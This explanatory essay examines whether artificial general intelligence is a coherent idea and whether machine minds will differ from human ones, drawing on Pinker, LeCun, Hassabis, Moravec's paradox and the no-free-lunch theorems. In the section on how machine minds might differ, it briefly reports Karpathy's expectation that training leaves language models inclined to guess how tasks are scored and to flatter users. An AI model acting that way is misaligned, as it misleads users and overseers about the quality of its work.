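# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent idea, and will machine intelligence be unlike ours?

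## What do the two claims say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is competent, or able to become competent, across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about how wide the range has to be and how competent the system has to be. Some scientists and philosophers reject the idea altogether. In a February 2023 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that AGI is incoherent, just as a "general machine" is incoherent. He said that real intelligence is a set of algorithms for solving particular kinds of problems.

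Pinker made another claim in the same interview, about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. He called it an "alien intelligence", capable of astonishing feats but not in the way a human mind is. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from a huge quantity of text to predict what comes next, and then usually gets further training to make it useful.

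The first claim is that something is wrong with the idea of AGI, and the second is that machine intelligence is or will be unlike ours. They are easy to confuse because the same people often make both, but the first is about a concept and the second is about machines. Each claim has several versions, which need different evidence.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about weapons and the danger of arms races. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people almost anywhere in industry or war. They had to be able to do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle without a human, but they did not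 have to be conscious or copy the brain.

The term caught on through a book about ambitious AI projects that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the obvious alternative was "strong AI", but philosophers already used that for a thesis about whether programs have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of systems such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

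Goertzel contrasted AGI with narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task or a small group of tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that the term appealed to researchers who felt that the field had become preoccupied with games like chess and forgotten its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else, and points out that the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that many researchers at a 2006 workshop in Bethesda had kept such ambitions quiet for fear of harming their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008.

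Goertzel called the word "general" in AGI problematic, because every real system will have limits and will handle some kinds of problems better than others. He added that one system can still be more general than another. Much of the later argument is about whether AGI is still a coherent idea if every system has such limits.

The term has since spread from a small research community to the largest technology companies. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test.

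### What the definitions disagree about

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions of AGI along two axes. The first separates systems that can already do tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do.

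Three examples show how much this matters. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This standard concerns what a system can already do, and the tasks are ones people are paid for. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson also focused on paid work, but he wanted "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people hold (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). A system that could do no job today but could learn any of them with training would meet Nilsson's standard and fail OpenAI's. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined what they called universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.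 Their standard, like OpenAI's, concerns what a system can do, but it covers an infinite range of tasks instead of only paid work.

How well a system performs is a separate question from how many kinds of task it can do. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, since people can ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas is judging the models by what they can do, whereas Bach is judging the same models by how efficiently they learn.

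The distinction also affects measurement. Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some benchmarks are exams written for people, such as the bar exam. Mitchell objects that a machine's high score on such an exam may reflect memorised training data and is weak evidence that the machine could do what a person with that score could do. Other benchmarks aim to test learning. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal without instructions.

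### Four complaints about the concept

People who object to AGI are objecting to at least four different things.

One objection is that the concept is contradictory, as "the largest whole number" is, because adding one to any candidate gives a larger one. Such a concept is incoherent in the strict sense that nothing could fit it. Goldfeder and colleagues make this objection to definitions that take human abilities as their standard. They argue that human abilities are specialised, so calling a human-like range "general" is a contradiction in terms. They make the point against François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC benchmarks, who wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

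This argument works only if "general" means "without limit". If generality comes in degrees, as Goertzel assumed, an intelligence can be general and still have limits, just as a general hospital can send some patients elsewhere. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing over a word, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. That may be true, but it supports choosing a better name (they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"), not the much stronger conclusion that the idea is incoherent.

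A more common complaint is that AGI is vague. A vague concept has clear cases and borderline cases, with no sharp boundary between them. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly are not, but no exact height separates the two groups. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term a "vague signifier", though part of their objection is a different one, that companies choose definitions to suit their finances. Writers on AGI use "vague" broadly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" fails to define any coherent property, because nobody has fixed which humans, which tasks, how to combine the scores, or what resources the machine may use. This shows only that the definition is incomplete, although the conclusion sounds like a charge of contradiction. "As fast as a horse" is incomplete in the same way until someone specifies which horse and over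 what distance.

Vagueness is also different from dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept to AGI. Such a term both describes and praises, so competent users go on disagreeing about it whatever the evidence. The paper's example is the dispute over researchers' 2023 claim that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in a language model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

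Another complaint is that AGI can be defined well enough, but nothing could satisfy the definition. Everyone understands what a perpetual-motion machine would be, for example, but physics rules it out. Goldfeder and colleagues say something similar of Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, since no system with finite resources could be strong across every computable environment. This complaint presupposes that the definition makes sense. In the Harvard Gazette, Pinker calls AGI incoherent but then shifts to this second complaint, comparing AGI to Superman's powers, which we can picture even though they may not be physically realisable. If we can picture something, it is probably not incoherent.

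Finally, someone might accept that AGI can be defined and achieved but still think it a poor goal. A school can likewise aim for the highest possible exam results, achieve them, and still serve its pupils badly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a poor goal, though they also find the term vague. They think it gives people with different aims the impression that they agree, and lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for. They also think it leaves the goal to be set by commercial incentives. As an example, they cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. They would rather see researchers pursue many specific goals.

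Different complaints about AGI need different replies. A single consistent definition is enough to answer the complaint that the idea contradicts itself, at least for AGI defined that way. If the complaint is that the term is vague, we can stipulate a precise meaning, as the law does when it sets an age for adulthood, though a vague word can be useful even without one. Building an AGI would refute the claim that it is impossible, but not the claim that it is a bad goal, since a working AGI could still turn out to have been the wrong thing to aim for.

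### Four ways in which machine minds might differ

The claim that machine intelligence will be unlike ours is much older than language models. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that computers, however intelligent they became, must always have "an intelligence alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*). He also doubted the idea of general intelligence, because he held that "intelligence" means nothing until one specifies a domain of thought and action.

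In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a recent version of this claim. He imagines a space of all the ways a mind could be organised, and places every animal, including humans, in one small region of it and language models somewhere else. He gives four kinds of reasons.

Some of the differences concern how each kind of intelligence arose. Natural selection shaped animals in dangerous surroundings, where failing at a vital task meant death. Language models begin by imitating human text. Developers then reward them for solving set problems, and companies favour the versions that users come back to. Pinker compares ChatGPT with children, who learn to talk from far less language. He puts its training at half a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 15,000 years to read.

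Other differences concern internal workings. An artificial network is not brain tissue, and its training algorithm is probably different from the brain's, which is still unknown. Animals learn throughout their lives, while the language models Karpathy describes run with fixed settings once training ends. Internal representations, the patterns of activity by which a brain or network encodes something, may also differ. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas finds no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models.

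A third kind of difference is in which tasks a mind does well. Karpathy calls language models jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. His example is a model that cannot count the letter "r" in "strawberry". That mistake is from earlier models, but the general point does not depend on it. Animals also differ from us in this way. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns.

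Finally, machines may differ from us in their motives, which here need only mean the tendencies in their behaviour. Evolution left animals with drives towards self-preservation, status and reproduction. Karpathy expects training to leave language models with other tendencies, such as guessing how a task will be scored and flattering the user.

Evidence for one of these differences is weak evidence for the others. A calculator and a clerk can produce the same sums by quite different means. Bats and birds evolved flight separately, yet both have wings. Almost nobody disputes that language models have an unusual origin. Karpathy thinks origin matters most in the long run, but he grants that the models' learning from human writing complicates the comparison.

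The claim also varies in strength. Weizenbaum said machine intelligence would "always" be alien to us, while on Karpathy's and Summerfield's views, how alien it becomes is partly up to us. Karpathy said that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, but that they could and should make the ghosts more animal-like over time. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the interview on his weblog. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, as summarised by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, thinks intelligence takes many forms, and that engineers should therefore build AI that thinks in ways people can follow.

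### Why neither claim entails the other

The writer Kevin Kelly argued for both claims in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He claimed that neither humans nor AIs will have general-purpose minds, and that AIs will think differently from humans because they run on different material. One can consistently accept either claim without the other.

Suppose engineers copied a human brain into software so exactly that the copy thought just as the original did. If no human mind is general, then the copy isn't general either, even though it thinks like a human. So the objection to AGI could be right even if some machine minds were just like ours. Conversely, Gubrud took AGI seriously and expected it to be "only roughly anthropomorphic", developing through unexpected forms and bypassing human equivalence.

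The copied brain is hypothetical, but Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, does reject AGI as a goal for the field while wanting machines to learn more as living creatures do. His company, AMI Labs, builds world models, systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) that he considers this closer to how infants and animals learn than training on text is. He also wants machines that outperform people at anything important, so they would resemble living creatures in how they learn but have very different abilities from ours.

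## Are human beings generally intelligent?

Human beings are the usual example of a general intelligence. If people are specialists, they aren't an example of one, and "human-level" and "general" don't mean the same thing. LeCun has held for years that people are specialists. In a May 2022 Facebook post, quoted in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022), he wrote that there is no such thing as AGI and that "even humans are specialized", though "human-level AI" might be a useful goal.

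One reply to LeCun is that he only dislikes the term "AGI". A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, includes the remark that he expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. That seems right about his forecasts, but he argues separately that human intelligence is not general.

### The case that people are specialists

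The fullest version comes from Goldfeder and colleagues. It goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution fitted human abilities to the tasks that mattered for survival in the physical world.
2. People adapt very well to tasks of that kind, but there are many other tasks at which they cannot reach a high level.
3. People cannot perceive their own blind spots, because they cannot conceive of most of the tasks outside their range.
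4. So they mistake their own range for generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues dispute two ideas of human generality. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about, handling objects and thinking abstractly. They reply that the same adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The other idea is that human intelligence can specialise in anything, since some people become doctors and others become plumbers or mathematicians. In response, they use Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, to show how far a human can adapt to chess. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because computers still beat him easily.

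The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports an interview in which LeCun gives a reason for this. Playing chess well means exploring a tree of possible continuations, and people lack the speed and memory to do it. If each position allows about 30 moves, there are about 810,000 possible sequences for the next four moves, and a computer can check them all in a moment.

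This shows that people play chess badly compared with machines. It doesn't show that people can learn only a narrow range of things, as the argument requires. Chess looks like evidence that people can learn a wide range of things, because nothing in human evolution rewarded skill at chess, yet most people can learn to play it. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that learning a task badly doesn't count. But if being good at chess means matching the best machine available, a program that beats Carlsen would stop being good at chess as soon as someone wrote a better one.

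Their other example, echolocation, works better. Some blind people learn to find their way by listening to the echoes of their own tongue clicks, but no amount of practice would let a person catch moths in the dark this way, as bats do.

The claim about blind spots is harder to assess. LeCun expressed it to an audience at Columbia University by saying that the problems people can imagine are simply the problems people can imagine (Currin 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). This would be true of any mind, however broad, so it gives us a reason to distrust our feeling of being general but no reason to think that our range is narrow. People also discover some of their blind spots. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or hear most bat calls, but scientists discovered both and built instruments to detect them.

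### Moravec's paradox

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is hard for computers, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that animals have been evolving to perceive and move for so long that we do both superbly without noticing the effort. Abstract thought, in his view, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because we have not mastered it yet.

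LeCun often makes comparisons like this. In the October 2024 Columbia talk, he said that the language models of the time could pass the bar exam but understood the world less well than a housecat. He added that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, but nobody had yet built a car that could drive itself everywhere.

Nobody has ever tested the paradox, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers seldom discuss either group, because they find the easy tasks dull and see no hope of solving the hard ones. They mostly discuss tasks on which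 people and machines differ, which makes it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. The essay adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when machines suddenly became much better at recognising objects.

If this criticism is right, we can't use the paradox to predict what machines will do next. But Goldfeder and colleagues need only a few examples of tasks, such as walking, that feel easy to people but are hard to compute. These examples show that our sense of a task's difficulty is a poor measure of its actual difficulty.

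They don't show that human abilities are narrow, and Moravec's explanation makes that conclusion harder to reach. If abstract thought is a recent trick that evolution has barely refined, then people who do mathematics have gone well beyond the tasks evolution fitted them for. The teenage driver is a similar case, since humans didn't evolve to drive. A defender of the specialisation argument could rightly reply that driving draws on eyesight and a sense of motion, which are ancient, but any creature that learns something new has to build on abilities it already has.

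### Counting what a brain could compute

LeCun also offers what he calls a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the AI Podcast. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, one eye sends the brain a pattern of a million bits. Recognising something, such as a face, then means answering yes or no to each possible pattern, and a rule that does this is a Boolean function. LeCun compares how many of these functions exist with how many a brain could compute.

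Two fibres have four possible patterns: both off, both on, only the first on, and only the second on. A rule assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible rules. With n fibres there are 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) rules, and both numbers grow very fast.

| Fibres | Possible patterns | Possible yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
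| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 2^(1.8 × 10^19) |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

(In the podcast's transcript, LeCun gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is really the number of patterns. The correct figure helps his argument.)

Suppose the brain has about 100 trillion connections and each takes about 30 bits to describe. A complete description of a brain is then about 3 × 10^15 bits long. There are only 2^(3 × 10^15) descriptions of that length, and two brains with the same description would compute the same function. So all possible human brains together could compute at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, which is almost none of them. The estimate of the brain's size hardly matters, because a brain a billion times more complex would still miss almost all of the functions.

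The arithmetic is correct, and LeCun concludes from the tiny fraction that people are "ridiculously specialized". But the same calculation applies to anything finite. A computer that could be set up to compute any of these functions would need 2^1,000,000 bits of memory, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The result doesn't depend on having a million fibres, since even an eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares has more yes-or-no functions than the brain has possible descriptions. If being unable to compute almost all of these functions makes a mind specialised, then every possible mind and machine is specialised, and the calculation doesn't distinguish people from any of them.

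Most of the missing functions have no rule. "Are more than half the fibres on?" has a simple one, but to specify most functions you would have to write out the answer to every pattern, as if someone had tossed a coin for each. We can prove this by counting again. There are only 2^k descriptions of k bits, so fewer than one function in 10^29 has a description even 100 bits shorter than its full list of answers.

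Nobody could learn a function like that from examples, because the answers seen so far carry no information about the next one. The only alternative is to memorise the whole list, which would not fit in the universe. So failing to learn these functions does not seem to count against anyone's generality.

LeCun answers that what looks patternless to us may have a pattern we cannot perceive. He gives the example of a gas. We can measure its pressure, volume and temperature, but these give us only a tiny amount of information compared with the position and momentum of every molecule. We call what we don't know about the gas its entropy, and the energy in it heat. He thinks it quite possible that the molecules' motion has a strong structure we cannot see.

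He is right that a pattern can be invisible to us. A well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, even though a short rule produced it. But the argument depends on how many of the functions with short rules people can learn. Those functions are a vanishingly small share of the total, so we can't work out that number by counting all the functions.

LeCun's other example from the same interview is more persuasive because it involves a task with plenty of structure. In it, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. No one has done the experiment, but his reasoning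 is plausible. If he is right, the visual cortex is built for a world in which nearby things belong together.

It might not show the same about a whole person, who can sometimes use reasoning to solve a problem that one part of the brain cannot. If an adult were given a long recording of the scrambled signals, fibres that carry neighbouring points would tend to switch on and off together. With a computer and some patience, the adult could use these correlations to work out the original arrangement and restore the picture.

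### Hassabis's reply

In December 2025, LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general".

Hassabis accepted part of LeCun's case. He granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. The theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when we average their performance equally over all possible problems. But in principle, he wrote, a general system with enough time, memory and data can learn anything computable, and human brains and large AI models are both "approximate Turing Machines".

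A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer with a long tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules, such as "If you are in state 3 and see a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go into state 5." One machine might only check whether a word is a palindrome. But Alan Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. A system is Turing-complete if it can do whatever the universal machine can do, given unlimited time and memory. The blogger vinidlidoo writes in *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)* that Hassabis was surely comparing brains to the universal machine, not to a machine that does only one task.

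A person with a pencil and enough paper is fairly obviously Turing-complete, although Goldfeder and colleagues say it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately so. Anyone who can read a Turing machine's table of rules can follow it by hand. The theory of computation started from this sort of work. It deals with what logicians call effective methods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines partly by whether a person could carry them out with only paper and pencil.

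The same definition shows a weakness in Hassabis's reply. An effective method must also demand "no insight or ingenuity" from the person who follows it. Turing-completeness is therefore about carrying out instructions, which a clerk can do without understanding them, whereas learning requires finding the right instructions. An old home computer with unlimited memory would also be Turing-complete, but nobody thinks it was generally intelligent.

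The blogger niplav goes further and suggests that even a tulip could run any program if someone arranged exactly the right things for it to grow towards and knock over. This is a lot of outside help, but niplav points out that the human in these arguments also gets help, in the form of a room with unlimited pens and paper.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused the two terms, and say that people have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence as Hassabis defines it. Even if brains are Turing-complete in principle, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

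This is a fair reply to the claim about unlimited resources, but it relies again on counting all possible functions, which raises the same difficulty. Almost any computer could meet Hassabis's standard and nothing could meet his critics', so neither standard helps us compare a person with a chimpanzee or a chess program. To do that, we would have to ask how many kinds of problem with some learnable structure a mind can master in a realistic amount of time. By that standard, generality comes in degrees, and people plainly have more of it than any other animal. LeCun also seems to allow for degrees. In the podcast, he had begun to say that people are "only slightly more general than" something else when the interviewer interrupted.

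### What do chess, writing and science show?

Hassabis's second argument doesn't depend on Turing machines. He wrote that Carlsen may not play perfect chess, but it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with everything else in modern civilisation "from science to 747s". They did it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Choe had similarly complained that LeCun's 2022 post didn't account for things like tool construction, agriculture and architecture.

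Chess is weak evidence that human intelligence is general, because people invented it for their own amusement and made it to suit themselves. It has a small board, a few kinds of piece and rules that a child can remember. Writing is similar, because people chose shapes that human eyes can easily tell apart. A species of specialists would also invent games and tools that fitted its speciality.

Science is much harder to explain in this way, because nobody designed atoms or distant galaxies to suit human brains. Quantum mechanics describes objects that behave like nothing a hunter-gatherer ever met, yet physicists learned to predict their behaviour very accurately. In LeCun's example of the gas, people cannot feel the molecules moving, but they worked out that heat is the motion of molecules and invented the concept of entropy to measure what they were missing. We cannot rule out that scientists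 have found only the parts of nature that happen to be simple enough for people. But the range of things they have understood is already far wider than the range of tasks that mattered for survival on the savannah, and the specialisation argument leads us to expect the two to be close.

The range of things people can do may depend on inherited knowledge as well as individual brains. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that children now learn programming and calculus, which was "completely outside the realm of possibility" for people a few hundred years ago. These children inherited more knowledge and spend their time learning different things, but he doesn't think they are more intelligent than their ancestors. This means human brains could do far more than people at any one time had discovered, which supports Hassabis's view. It also means a person alone, without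 teachers or books, might look much more like the specialist LeCun describes.

Whether human beings are generally intelligent therefore depends largely on whether we count their tools and culture. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that, with modern computers, it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays chess much better than Carlsen. But human beings write such programs. If we count their tools, people are extremely good at chess and can detect ultrasound, but without tools they lose at chess and can echolocate only a little. Hassabis is impressed by what people can do with their tools, while his critics are measuring what people can do without them.

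The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural". She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but that flexibility also makes them bad at long-term planning. She expects machines to face similar conflicts. If she is right, no mind can be the best at everything. But most children do eventually learn to plan, and a mind could be second best at a great many things and still be general in Goertzel's sense.

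## Do mathematical results rule out a general intelligence?

When Hassabis defended general intelligence against LeCun, he conceded that the no-free-lunch theorem forces every finite system to specialise to some degree. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, go further and argue that the theorem makes AGI infeasible under any definition that covers everything computable. Angshul Majumdar also relies on the theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* and adds several theorems of his own. If these arguments work, the obstacle is mathematical and better engineering won't remove it.

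### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1996, David Wolpert published a no-free-lunch theorem about learning from examples. In 1997, he and William Macready published another about searching for the best solution to a problem.

In the learning version, a learner sees some inputs with their correct answers and then has to predict the answers for inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose each answer is 0 or 1, and call the function that gives the correct answers f. Wolpert averaged a learner's performance over every possible f, counting each one equally. For every learner A, the result is the same:

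(1/N) × Σ error(A, f) = 1/2, summing over all N possible functions f

Here error(A, f) is the share of unseen inputs that A gets wrong when f is the truth. So on average, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, no better than tossing a coin.

A small example shows why. As in LeCun's calculation, two bits give four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) and 16 possible functions. Suppose a learner has seen that the answers to 00, 01 and 10 are all 0. Only two of the 16 functions fit. One always gives 0, and the other gives 1 only for 11. Whatever the learner guesses for 11, it is right under one function and wrong under the other. The same is true for each of the eight possible sets of three answers, so every learner guesses the fourth answer correctly for exactly 8 of the 16 functions.

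*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone predicting on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each morning from the ones before. Every rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the remaining one. Someone who expects each bowl to be like the one before therefore has the same overall record across the eight histories as someone who expects the opposite.

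For the search version, imagine looking for the highest point in a landscape, one spot at a time, without visiting any spot twice. Wolpert and Macready compared two search methods, a₁ and a₂, over every possible landscape f:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summing over all f

Here d is a list of the heights found in m steps, and P is the probability that the method produces that list. The equation holds for any two methods, so climbing uphill finds high ground no faster, on average, than walking downhill. In almost all possible landscapes, you can't predict the height of one spot from the height of the spot next to it. The result sounds absurd because real hills are smooth.

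### Giving simple functions more weight

Both theorems depend on giving every function equal weight. Suppose instead that simpler functions turn up more often. If the two bits are a and b, we can measure a function's complexity by the number of symbols in its shortest formula, using only a, b, 0, 1, NOT, AND and OR. We then halve the function's weight for each extra symbol.

| Answers to 00, 01, 10 | Formula if the answer to 11 is 0 | Formula if the answer to 11 is 1 |
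|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 (1 symbol) | a AND b (3) |
| 0, 0, 1 | a AND NOT b (4) | a (1) |
| 0, 1, 0 | NOT a AND b (4) | b (1) |
| 0, 1, 1 | (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) (8) | a OR b (3) |
| 1, 0, 0 | NOT (a OR b) (4) | (a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b) (8) |
| 1, 0, 1 | NOT b (2) | a OR NOT b (4) |
| 1, 1, 0 | NOT a (2) | NOT a OR b (4) |
| 1, 1, 1 | NOT (a AND b) (4) | 1 (1) |

A learner that always picks the shorter formula is now right about 86% of the time, compared with about 14% for one that always picks the longer formula.

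A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let it prefer some generalisations of its data to others. Here the bias is a preference for short formulas. Without a bias, a learner can't infer anything about the answers it hasn't seen from those it has. It can learn if its bias suits the world, but can do worse than guessing if the bias doesn't.

Which functions count as simple depends on the language. Suppose we replace OR with XOR, which means "exactly one of". The function in the fourth row that needed eight symbols now needs only three ("a XOR b"), while "a or b" needs six. After seeing the answers 0, 1, 1, the same learner would guess 0 instead of 1.

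### Does the real world have enough structure?

Counting all functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next answer is as likely to be 0 as 1 no matter how many answers a learner has seen. In 1995 Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, called this "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It isn't surprising that all learners do equally badly under this assumption.

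Wolpert wrote that he wasn't claiming that all algorithms are equal in practice, only that nobody can prove one better without assuming something about the world. He answered the objection that the real world isn't random by arguing that as many unequal weightings of the possible functions favour learner A over learner B as favour B over A, so anyone who uses A has to show that the real weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, who needs a reason for weighting all functions equally and doesn't have one. They also doubt that it means anything to say that the universe draws learning problems from a probability distribution.

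The difficulty behind Wolpert's argument is real, but much older than AI. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we can't prove that the future will resemble the past without arguing in a circle. The problem applies to people, animals and narrow AI as much as to AGI, and people learn anyway.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence that real problems share structure. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A long series of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

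One theorem shows that if a dataset is labelled at random, almost certainly no model can beat guessing by more than about K/n bits per example, where K is the length of the model's description in bits and n is the number of examples. A model a million bits long could memorise the answers to a small dataset, but on a billion examples it would beat guessing by only about a thousandth of a bit on each. So if we count all possible datasets equally, no model could learn almost any of them.

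Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets are very different from randomly labelled ones. They trained neural networks to classify images and rows of tables, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. The compressed labels, the network and the decompression code together were usually far smaller than a plain list of the labels, which would almost never happen with random labels. They also took a type of network designed for pictures and trained it on tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. The network learned the tables well, even though neighbouring columns in a table need not be related in the way neighbouring pixels in a picture usually are.

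Language models also favour simple sequences. GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the formulas generating them became more complex. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random parameters, tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

These datasets probably exaggerate how orderly the world is, because people rarely publish a table in which they found nothing to predict. That bias hardly matters for this argument, because the problems people want machines to solve are selected in the same way. A more serious limit, which Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge, is that a preference for simplicity doesn't let a network learn everything simple. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out some procedures that a short program could.

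### What the theorems do rule out

A weaker result holds without averaging. For every learner that works only from data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. In the two-bit example, the learner that prefers short formulas in a language with OR fails on "exactly one of a and b", while a learner that always guesses 0 for the input 11 gets it right.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but they point out that many standard methods use both data and a model, meaning a set of hypotheses supplied by the user. One such method picks the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. For suitable sets, mathematicians can prove that with enough data this does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the set, but they can't prove that any of the hypotheses is good. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) puts it, such methods have a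 justification relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification.

A general intelligence might apply the same methods everywhere and change its assumptions to suit the problem. But if it chose those assumptions from its own experience, the system as a whole would be learning only from data, so there would still be problems it couldn't learn.

So no machine can be good at every problem that someone could define. This rules out an AGI with no limits, but hardly anyone working on AGI expects one. OpenAI's charter and Nilsson's definition, for example, are about the jobs people do, which don't include predicting coin tosses.

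The theorems don't support specialising either. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from them that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem, and that AI should therefore specialise. But a specialist also does no better than chance when we count all problems equally. Their argument needs the further claim that some problems matter more than others, and if we accept that, a system could also fit a very broad range of the problems that matter.

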